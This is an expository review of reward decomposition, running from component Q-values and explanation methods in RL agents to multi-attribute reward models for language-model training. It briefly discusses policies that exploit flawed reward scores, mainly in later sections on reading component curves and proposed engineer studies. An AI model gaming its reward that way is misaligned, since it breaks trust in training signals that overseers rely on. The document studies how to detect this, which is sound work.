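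Sarsa has a different drawback, because its values include the effects of the random actions agents take to explore during training. Developers usually turn exploration off afterward, so the values no longer describe the policy being used. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn accurate values for them.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used decomposed Q-learning, which they adapted from earlier work on teams of agents. At each update, the algorithm first finds a⁺, the next action with the highest summed value. It then moves every component value toward

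rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺),

where s′ is the next situation.

| Method | Next action assumed in each component's update | Policy that the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | Best for that component alone | A different policy for each component |
| Decomposed Sarsa | The one the agent takes, including random exploration | The exploring policy |
| Decomposed Q-learning | Best for the sum of all components | The final policy without exploration |

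The researchers prove that decomposed Q-learning converges to the best policy and the correct component values when a table stores a separate value for every situation and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, where they could calculate the true values, their neural network versions of decomposed Q-learning and Sarsa ended with almost no error, but the hybrid architecture's errors remained large.

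### Explaining one choice

With correct component values, it is possible to break down why an agent prefers one action to another. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, introduced the reward difference explanation. For actions a and b, it lists the difference for each component:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b).

A positive difference is a reason to choose a, and a negative one is a reason to choose b. If the components have weights, each difference needs to include its component's weight.

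A long list of differences is hard to read, so Erwig and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of positive differences that outweighs all the negative ones. Suppose the differences are +5, +2, +1, −3 and −1. The negative differences add up to −4, so the +5 alone is enough. To find the set, one can add the positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum outweighs the negative ones.

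Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set to show why every reason in the first set is necessary. They total the positive set without its smallest member, then find the smallest set of negative differences that exceeds this total. If the +5 in the example were a +3, the positive set would be +3 and +2. Without the +2, only 3 would be left, and only the −3 and the −1 together exceed that, so the second set would contain both. In the original example, removing the +5 leaves nothing, so the second set needs only the −3.

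Erwig and colleagues tried the method on a grid where an agent collects fruit and avoids lightning. The reward had nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one situation, the agent went right instead of left because a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions, one component was enough to explain the choice in the vast majority of cases.

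The length of an explanation also depends on how the programmer splits the reward. If the programmer split the +5 in the example into five components of +1, the explanation would need four reasons instead of one, though the agent would make the same choice. The fruit grid result is therefore weak evidence of how compact explanations would be elsewhere.

Juozapaitis and colleagues intended the explanations mainly for developers, and ran a separate study with non-experts. They tested their tool on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing, the simulation includes shaping rewards, which programmers add to guide the agent during training, such as rewards for staying upright and for getting close to the landing pad. Near the pad, avoiding a crash should have been the main concern, but the explanations consisted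 mostly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The same happened at most other points they examined, even though the agents landed safely.

The explanations made this visible without another training run. The researchers write that, to their knowledge, their approach is the only way to observe it. That seems too strong, since a developer could also retrain the agent without the shaping rewards and see what changes.

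They also found that some penalties had large positive values under the hybrid architecture, which is impossible for a component that only subtracts points. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it could push a prediction slightly above zero. The learning rule then used that prediction as part of its next target, so the error grew. A developer who saw only the total value could easily have missed this, because the total can correctly be positive or negative.

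### Adding component values to an existing algorithm

Most of this early work involved choosing from a short list of moves. Robots usually need continuous actions, such as how much force to apply to each joint. Developers often train them with actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how to split the critic:

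1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, but use only that component's reward.
3. Add the weighted outputs to recover the total value, and use it to improve the actor as usual.

All outputs describe the current policy, so the component values add up correctly. The weights enter only in the third step, so a developer can calculate the current policy's value under different weights. This doesn't predict how the policy would change if it were trained with those weights.

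The researchers applied the template to soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. They treated the bonus as one more component. This first version performed clearly worse than the original algorithm, so they made two fixes.

The first concerned a safeguard in soft actor-critic. The actor tends to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates, so the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The first version took the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose one critic gives two components values of 6 and 2, while the other gives them 3 and 6. The critics' totals are 8 and 9, so standard soft actor-critic would use 8. Taking the minimum for each component gives 3 + 2 = 5, well below either total. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the component values from whichever critic had the lower total,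 here 6 and 2.

The second repair changed how the critic learns. The critic's outputs share most of its network, so an update that improves one component's predictions can make another's worse. The researchers used conflict-averse gradient descent, which reweights the components' updates to help the one that would otherwise improve least. In practice, this tended to reduce the weight of components with very large errors.

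They compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks. With both repairs, the decomposed algorithm scored slightly higher than the original overall, but its results varied more. Without the second repair, it scored the same as or slightly below the original on most tasks but much lower on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Episodes in Ant rarely end in failure, so the critic was trained on few examples of the sudden loss of future reward when they do. Its errors on those examples were large enough to destabilize training. Removing these endings closed most of the gap.

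They suggest that the original algorithm may have performed better because positive and negative components partly cancel in the total, so its critic only had to predict what was left. If so, an accurate total value does not guarantee accurate component values.

The second repair made training much slower. On one walking task, the original algorithm completed 174 training steps per second, the decomposed version with only the first repair completed 142, and the decomposed version with both repairs completed 26.

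### Large values with little influence

A component's value doesn't show how much it affects the agent's choices. For example, a walking robot might earn a constant bonus for every moment it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. Suppose it can choose among three actions with these values:

| Action | Staying upright | Moving forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 90 | 4 | 94 |
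| Normal step | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Stand still | 91 | 2 | 93 |

The reward for staying upright makes up more than 90 percent of every total reward, but the robot would choose a normal step with or without it. If the reward for moving forward were removed, the robot would stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the same point with three reward components. One has a large value but almost no influence on the choice of action, because its value is nearly the same for every action.

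They introduce a metric to measure this. Ideally, influence would be the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy trained without the component. This would require training a separate policy for each component, so the researchers approximate it with a single small step of improvement. The influence of component i is

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖,

where a is the policy's chosen action, λ is the step size and Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the action would raise the value fastest, and ‖ ‖ gives the length of the difference.

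Since Q minus Q₋ᵢ is wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to λ|wᵢ| × ‖∇Qᵢ(s, a)‖. A component's influence is therefore proportional to the size of its weight and to how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. Adding a constant of any size doesn't change the steepness, so a constant has no influence, just as a constant score has no effect under the covariance rule.

The approximation can differ from the ideal. When an action exactly maximizes the total value and is not at a control limit, the weighted gradients sum to zero. If only two components vary with the action, their weighted gradients are equal and opposite, so the approximation assigns them the same influence, even though removing one might move the best action much farther than removing the other.

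To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divided each one's influence by the sum of all the influences. In Lunar Lander, they plotted these shares over training. The crash penalty started with a large share that then shrank, while the landing reward had little influence early on. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout, which fits what Juozapaitis and colleagues had found with a different method. Several other components never had much influence. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these might be unnecessary or might need more attention, but the plot alone isn't enough to determine which.

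### Three diagnoses

One diagnosis concerned information missing from the agent's observations. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat near the end of successful episodes, although the actual discounted return kept rising as the reward got closer. The simulation waits many steps after touchdown before it grants the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during that time, so they don't show how much of the wait has passed.

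The researchers added a feature that measures the time since the spacecraft stopped moving. They trained new value networks on recorded flights, with and without the feature, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the feature reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.52 to 0.996. This confirms the diagnosis, although the test measured prediction quality, not whether the agent landed better.

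The researchers also found wrong predictions for the crash penalty. The penalty can never be positive, but the predicted value wavered around zero once the agent had learned to land. To make the error more visible for this demonstration, they had cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000. They limited the training targets to zero or below and penalized positive predictions. This made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's performance.

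The third diagnosis led to a change in behavior. In a walking task with obstacles, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for falling. Early in training, the robot often stood still. The fall penalty had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, whose predicted value was close to zero. A robot that acts at random falls much more often than it walks, so it learns to avoid falling before it learns that moving forward earns reward.

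To test this explanation, MacGlashan and colleagues started the fall penalty at 1 percent of its normal weight and raised it to nearly full weight over a million training steps. Across ten runs, these robots made significantly more progress over the first 200,000 steps than robots trained with a constant penalty. This is the strongest of the three demonstrations, because the researchers changed the component they suspected and the behavior changed as predicted. But the algorithm eventually learned good policies for Lunar Lander and the walking task without any of these fixes. The researchers present the demonstrations as illustrations, and they didn't test whether component values help developers find faults faster.

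### What carries over to language models

In most preference training, the reward model or judge scores a response once, after the policy has finished it. If the whole response counts as one action, there are no later rewards to predict, so the value of component i is its score, sᵢ. The component's value for a prompt is its expected score over the policy's responses, which a component curve estimates directly. Ordinary GRPO doesn't use a critic, so it avoids the prediction errors that MacGlashan and colleagues found, but it also has no Q-function for calculating their influence metric.

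The requirement of a shared policy still applies, and a normal training log meets it automatically because every component scores the same responses. The requirement is not met if a developer trains one policy for helpfulness and another for safety, then adds their best scores to estimate what a single policy could achieve. As in Cliffworld, that sum may be higher than any single policy can reach.

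Reward difference explanations are easy to apply to preference training. For two responses to the same prompt, the weighted differences between their component scores show why one earned a higher total. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of components that was enough to decide the result.

The main difference is that Lunar Lander's program calculates rewards from exact records of fuel use and crashes, whereas a language model's scores for helpfulness and safety are usually estimates. Lunar Lander's rewards may encourage the wrong behavior, as shaping rewards sometimes do, but each one measures what its programmer defined. MacGlashan and colleagues could therefore find faulty value predictions by comparing them with the rewards the agent received. Comparing a language model's predicted safety scores with later safety scores would also show whether the predictions were accurate,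 but both could be wrong about whether the responses were safe.

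## Studies of how people read decomposed rewards

MacGlashan and colleagues diagnosed faults from component values, but they had built the tools and knew the tasks well. Other researchers have tested whether separate reward values help people who had no part in building the agent. In most of these experiments, participants look at bars that show how much of each kind of reward an agent expects from an action, then answer questions about the agent. The bars generally helped people work out what an agent was trying to achieve, but helped less reliably with predicting what it would do next.

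Few studies have tested how people read decomposed rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers 238 papers that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning agents, and only 55 of them include a user study. Eight of the works in the survey use reward decomposition to explain an agent's choice of action, and not all of those tested it on people.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

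Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most had played real-time strategy games, in which players command units in battle, for at least ten hours. The researchers built a much simpler game of this type, in which the agent must attack one of four objects on each map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its allies are hit. Its reward has six components, such as damage to an enemy fort and the destruction of a friendly one.

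Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. What else they saw depended on their group:

- The control group saw only the map, the agent's action and the score.
- The saliency group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game that most affected the agent's predictions.
- The rewards group saw reward bars for every possible attack instead of saliency maps.
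- The fourth group saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers graded these descriptions to measure each person's understanding of the agent, or mental model. Four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score, were worth 25 percent each, with small adjustments for finer points and mistakes.

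Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The bars therefore seem to have contributed to the improvement, but the study doesn't show that they are enough without the maps.

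The result closest to debugging concerns a flaw in the agent's value estimates. The agent had learned with Sarsa, whose values include the effects of random exploration. Its bars therefore showed large expected losses from hitting allies even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no other option. About half of the 124 participants saw the bars. Only eight of them, or around one in eight, mentioned the exaggerated losses, and no other participants did.

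The prediction results were more mixed. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. For four decisions, at least 75 percent of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. In another case, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally, and 13 of the 19 people who predicted this were in groups with reward bars. But when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone in the rewards group predicted incorrectly. The agent's own health was important to that choice, and the researchers suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see this.

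Seeing both explanations also had drawbacks. In three decisions, the group with both made the least accurate predictions and the control group made the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time, compared with the control group, than the sum of what each explanation added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

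### Identifying an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two kinds of reward an agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither. In one study, 127 people judged agents that drove on a simulated highway and earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the rightmost lane. In the other, 159 people judged agents that played Ms. Pac-Man and differed in how much weight they gave to ordinary pills, power pills and eating ghosts.

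The researchers compared reward bars with policy summaries, which present selected moments of an agent's behavior. They used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the choice of action greatly affects the agent's expected reward. Two groups saw these moments, and two saw moments sampled at random. In each pair, one group watched short videos without bars, and the other saw still images with bars.

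Participants who saw bars were more accurate in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 in the highway game and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant overall gain in either game, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged this agent correctly 55 percent of the time when they saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments, and 44 percent of the time when they saw bars with random moments. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

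Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favored the bars. A person could answer many questions by checking which bar was taller, without understanding how the agent behaved. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The highway result is better evidence because the correct answers there followed from the rewards used in training. The agents had the hybrid reward architecture, so the bars showed the values they used to choose actions, which were not necessarily good predictions of the rewards they would collect.

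Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, returned to the highway with a different kind of video. It shows what happened after the agent's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw three types. Average accuracy in identifying the agents' priorities was as follows:

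| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behavior only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Videos and bars together were significantly better than either alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but it can't explain the same result in the first study. The combined display also included bars for both actions, while the bars-only display had them just for the chosen action. Some of the improvement may have come from comparing two sets of bars, as in a reward difference explanation.

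These studies disagree about whether people benefit from more information alongside reward bars. Amitai and colleagues found a large gain from adding videos, Septon and colleagues found no overall gain from adding HIGHLIGHTS, and Anderson and colleagues found that the fullest display improved descriptions but was associated with worse predictions in some situations. One likely reason is that HIGHLIGHTS changes which moments people see, whereas the videos of Amitai and colleagues show the consequences of an action, which the bars leave out. But the questions and displays also differed, and none of the three studies tested all these additions together.

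### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations made them more accurate. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 53 percent of people ranked the combination last, although it produced the most accurate answers. In the first study, the people who saw only a summary were the least accurate but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences weren't significant. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars made people more accurate than HIGHLIGHTS videos did, but not more confident or satisfied.

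Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, studied confidence in more detail. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. One kind split the expected reward by time instead of by type, showing how much reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps.

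With this explanation, people correctly identified the agent's goal 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most of the improvement came from the agent that tried to die, whose goal people identified 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so the sign alone was enough to identify it. For the other three, accuracy averaged about 30 percent. People did better with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, identifying 53 percent of the goals.

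The result is relevant to component curves, because participants had to infer behavior from a series of numbers over time and mostly couldn't. It doesn't count against reward bars, which name the type of reward. Participants also had little sense of when they were right. Among answers about the reward series that they marked "very confident," 35.5 percent were correct, almost the same as the overall rate. A third type of explanation described only the agent's next action in words. People rated their understanding of it nearly as highly as their understanding of the videos, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5, but they identified only 28.7 percent of the goals from it. A team that asks its engineers whether a dashboard is clear may therefore learn very little about how accurately they read it.

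### From single decisions to training curves

Engineers might do better than these participants, most of whom were laypeople, but expertise doesn't guarantee it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners had to choose reward functions that would improve a policy. When they saw only the reward functions, 55 percent chose no better than chance. Feedback on how well each reward function matched human preferences helped most of them, though three made perfect choices without it. Choosing a reward function is a different task from reading a log, but both require people to connect reward numbers with behavior.

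Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, came closer to studying an engineer at a dashboard. They split 73 software engineers into a group with a dashboard called XRL-DINE and a control group without it. According to Saulières, the technique behind the dashboard combines reward decomposition with other methods. The researchers measured how well participants answered concrete questions, how confident they were and how they used the dashboard. This design distinguishes real help from perceived help, but the questions were about the agent's decision-making, and the dashboard explains decisions at important time steps. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), which tested an explanation system with reinforcement learning developers, leaves debugging and visualizing the learning process to future work.

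None of these studies asked anyone to read component curves from the training of a language model. People reading reward bars compare a few numbers for a decision the experimenter has already selected, while an engineer looking for a regression has to notice a change somewhere in thousands of training steps and decide whether it is more than noise. Suppose a healthy run has ten component curves, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of showing a worrying dip by accident. The chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and it rises with each added curve. Anderson and colleagues counted the people who noticed their agent's exaggerated fear, but they had no agent without the flaw for comparison, so they couldn't measure how often people would report a fault that isn't there.

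Second, the game and driving rewards were exact, while the scores for a language model's responses are usually estimates. An engineer can therefore read a curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the responses, and a better display of the same score won't correct that mistake.

Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers logs from runs whose outcomes are already known, including healthy runs, runs with a regression and runs in which the policy exploited a flawed score. One group would see only the total reward, a second would also see the component curves, and a third would see both plus scores from a held-out evaluator. The researchers could then compare how many problems each group found, how early, and how many false alarms it raised. Component curves might help people find regressions but make them less likely to suspect exploitation, since a set of rising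 scores can look like confirmation that training is going well.

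## How language reward models produce several scores

A language model's component scores usually come from judges that grade criteria or from neural networks trained to predict ratings, unlike the rewards in most games. To interpret a learned score's curve, an engineer has to know what the raters measured, how the network learned from their ratings, and how the scores combine into the total.

### Ratings for each attribute

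Several later reward models were trained on the HelpSteer dataset or its successor. For HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and about 200 people in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

| Attribute | What a higher rating means | Average rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
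|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | More useful overall | 2.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | All relevant facts, without errors | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | Clearer and more consistent | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Takes more expertise to write | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | More detail | 1.53 | 0.26 |

The raters judged each response on its own instead of comparing it with others. This saves work, because comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 judgments, while rating them takes ten.

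Verbosity and complexity only describe a response, so a rise in either curve is neither good nor bad in itself. Helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated, so a rise in both curves may reflect a single improvement. The four attributes other than helpfulness together explain 73 percent of its variance, so they don't capture everything raters meant by helpfulness.

Correctness also combines accuracy and completeness. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor dataset, tells raters to give a 3 to a mostly accurate response that leaves out a little information, and a 2 to one that mixes correct and incorrect information. If the average falls, the policy may be omitting more or making more false claims, and the curve doesn't show which. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two responses each and keeps the same five attributes.

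### Two ways to train a head

A reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and turns them into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A head is often just a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

sᵢ = vᵢ · h(x, y).

Here vᵢ is the list of coefficients for attribute i. To train the heads on ratings, developers minimize the squared error, added up over the attributes:

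(s₁ − a₁)² + (s₂ − a₂)² + … + (sₙ − aₙ)²,

where aᵢ is the rating that a person gave. This method, regression, ties each score to the rating scale, so a predicted 3 means roughly what the raters meant by 3.

If a network trained with squared error can't distinguish two kinds of response, its best prediction for both is their average rating. A head that can't detect an attribute at all will therefore predict about the same score for every response, and its curve will stay flat whatever the policy does. A flat safety curve may mean either that safety hasn't changed or that the head can't detect the change.

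A preference head learns from pairs instead. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula:

−log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one. Preference pairs are easier to collect than ratings of several attributes, but they carry less information. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

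Some heads also estimate their own uncertainty, which could help engineers interpret a flat curve. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, give each attribute a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ. The version that did best on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, draws a score from this distribution during training and squares its error. On average, that loss is

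(μ − a)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0, however much raters disagree. Training by maximum likelihood rewards an honest estimate of σ, but it scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower. The researchers report that low-uncertainty predictions were more reliable, so σ may still be informative, but it isn't a calibrated error bar.

### ArmoRM

The 2024 paper by Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced ArmoRM, which combines 19 attribute scores with weights that depend on the prompt. They built it in four steps:

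1. They started with an 8-billion-parameter network already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and froze it.
2. They fitted 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets.
3. They corrected the scores for their correlation with verbosity.
4. They trained a small network, the gate, to choose the weights for each prompt.

The 19 attributes comprise HelpSteer's five, five from the UltraFeedback dataset, five about code, one about safety and three overall quality scores. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. No dataset rates all 19 attributes, so the loss omits missing ratings. Some attributes appear twice. For example, ArmoRM has separate heads for helpfulness as rated by people in HelpSteer and by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. If the two helpfulness curves diverge during a run, the policy may have found something that GPT-4 rates more generously than people do. But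 both heads use the same hidden state, so they can also be wrong at the same time.

The third step deals with a bias toward long answers. Most of the 19 scores rose with the verbosity score, so any weighted average with positive weights would have favored verbose responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ − λᵢ s_verbosity.

ArmoRM sets λᵢ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback responses. Rank correlation gives no simple formula for λᵢ. With the ordinary correlation coefficient, λᵢ would be the covariance of the original score and the verbosity score, divided by the variance of the verbosity score. For example, if helpfulness and verbosity had the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, λᵢ would be 0.6.

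The gate reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to one. It learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss while everything else stays frozen. The total reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. If gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for attribute i on prompt x, then

R = Σ gᵢ(x) sᵢ − [Σ gᵢ(x) λᵢ] × s_verbosity.

The second term is a verbosity penalty that varies by prompt. Curves of the uncorrected scores don't include it, so helpfulness can appear to rise because the policy is writing more, even though the extra length earns little or no reward. Engineers need the corrected scores to tell when this is happening.

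ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The comparison with the starting model doesn't isolate a single change, since ArmoRM was also trained on attribute ratings that the starting model didn't use. The paper reports no policy training, so it doesn't show whether the scores stay accurate once a policy optimizes them.

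### Weights that depend on the prompt

When a gate sets the weights for each prompt, a component's score can rise during training while its contribution to the total falls, or the reverse. In the following hypothetical run, the gate assigns safety a low weight for an algebra problem and a high weight for a question about mixing cleaning products.

| Prompt | Safety weight | Safety, step 0 | Safety, step 300 | Contribution, step 0 | Contribution, step 300 |
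|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The component curve shows safety rising from 0.85 to 0.90. But safety contributes less to the total than before, because it got worse on the prompt where it matters most. Multiplying the average weight by the average score doesn't fix this, since

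average(g × s) = average(g) × average(s) + Cov(g, s),

where the covariance is taken across prompts. In the example, it falls from +0.0175 to −0.035. An engineer who logs only average scores can't see that change. Plotting the weighted contribution next to the score reveals it, as does a separate safety curve for the prompts with a high safety weight.

All responses to one prompt get the same weights, so for that prompt the total is an ordinary weighted sum and the covariance rule applies as before. If the gate is frozen, the weights on a fixed set of prompts stay the same throughout a run. But if the mix of prompts changes between batches, the average contribution can change even if the policy hasn't.

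### Separating length from quality

ArmoRM removes verbosity after training its heads. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the separation into training. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, and the sum of the two has to predict people's preferences. Since a sum alone doesn't determine its parts, they add a second loss:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

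The length loss term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a perfect positive correlation with it. After the reward model is trained, the length head is discarded and the policy is trained on the quality score alone.

To test this, the researchers trained policies with many settings and compared each policy's score from a judge with its average response length. At similar lengths, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best trained with an ordinary reward model. This was true for two reinforcement learning algorithms, even when the ordinary reward model had a length penalty, a cap on extreme rewards and a larger tuning budget.

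If longer answers really are more complete, the method loses some of the reward for completeness to the length head, which is not used to train the policy. The method also addresses only flaws that developers can name and measure, so a preference for confident language would remain in the quality head.

A quality score that is uncorrelated with length in the reward model's training data may become correlated with it during policy training because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the policy's responses keep changing. The same concern applies to ArmoRM's fixed λ values. Engineers can check for this at each checkpoint by measuring the correlation between quality score and token count across several responses to the same prompt. If the correlation moves away from zero, either the reward has started to favor length again or longer answers have become better, and someone has to read the responses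 to find out which.

### Weighting rules by their ratings

Another way to set the weights is to use the spread of each attribute's ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they measured accuracy, which is how often the response that people preferred got the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy H of the ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and largest if all ratings are equally common. Accuracy was lower for rules with higher entropy, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules.

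Their method, ENCORE, gives rule k a weight proportional to

e^(−Hₖ/2).

With these weights, the reward model was right on 88.5 percent of RewardBench's safety pairs, compared with 85.5 percent for equal weights and 86.0 percent for a gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five safety tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent. The study didn't train a policy.

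Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that a rule with maximum entropy gets almost no weight when training learns the weights from preferences. But the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones, which high entropy doesn't imply. Suppose one rule gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0, while another gives every response 0.9. The first rule ranks all pairs correctly but has an entropy of 0.69, while the second can't rank any pair and has an entropy of zero. ENCORE would give the second rule 59 percent of the weight and the first 41 percent.

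The researchers think a capable judge is unlikely to give constant ratings, and a rule with constant ratings wouldn't affect ordinary GRPO. A rule with nearly constant ratings is riskier under GDPO, because ENCORE's large weight would multiply any noise that the normalization had already magnified. The entropy weights are therefore better suited to comparing rules whose ratings all vary a fair amount, and developers with preference labels should also check each rule's accuracy.

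### Training both kinds of head together

Attribute ratings are scarcer than preference pairs, and reward models trained on ratings alone often perform worse. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a preference head and several attribute heads on the same network by adding the Bradley–Terry loss to the regression loss. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter network, joint training raised the attribute heads' score on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9.

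After training, developers can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or both. But a plain average of HelpSteer's attributes rewards verbosity.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the attributes, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score. More exactly, the covariances between the preference score and each attribute must not add up to a negative number. Some attributes can therefore move the other way, as long as others make up for it. Under this assumption and some technical conditions,

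average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants and c isn't negative. The researchers take this to mean that a response with a high preference score must also have reasonably good attributes.

The inequality is informative only when ε is small, because one of the technical conditions is that the hidden states are bounded, and an inequality of this form then always holds for a large enough ε. It also concerns only the average, so safety could collapse while coherence and verbosity rise. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary responses, since people usually prefer responses with better ratings, but it may not hold for the unusual responses that a policy might write to exploit the reward.

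The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter policies on prompts from a different dataset than the one used for the reward models, and scored the responses with a larger held-out reward model. The held-out score fell during training with ODIN but rose with joint training, which ended with a higher score than any of the alternatives. Averaging a separate preference model and a separate attribute model also avoided the decline. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses instead of training a policy, this pair did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was too weak.

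The advantage was less clear with a 7-billion-parameter reward network and unfamiliar prompts, because even the ordinary reward model showed no clear sign of exploitation.

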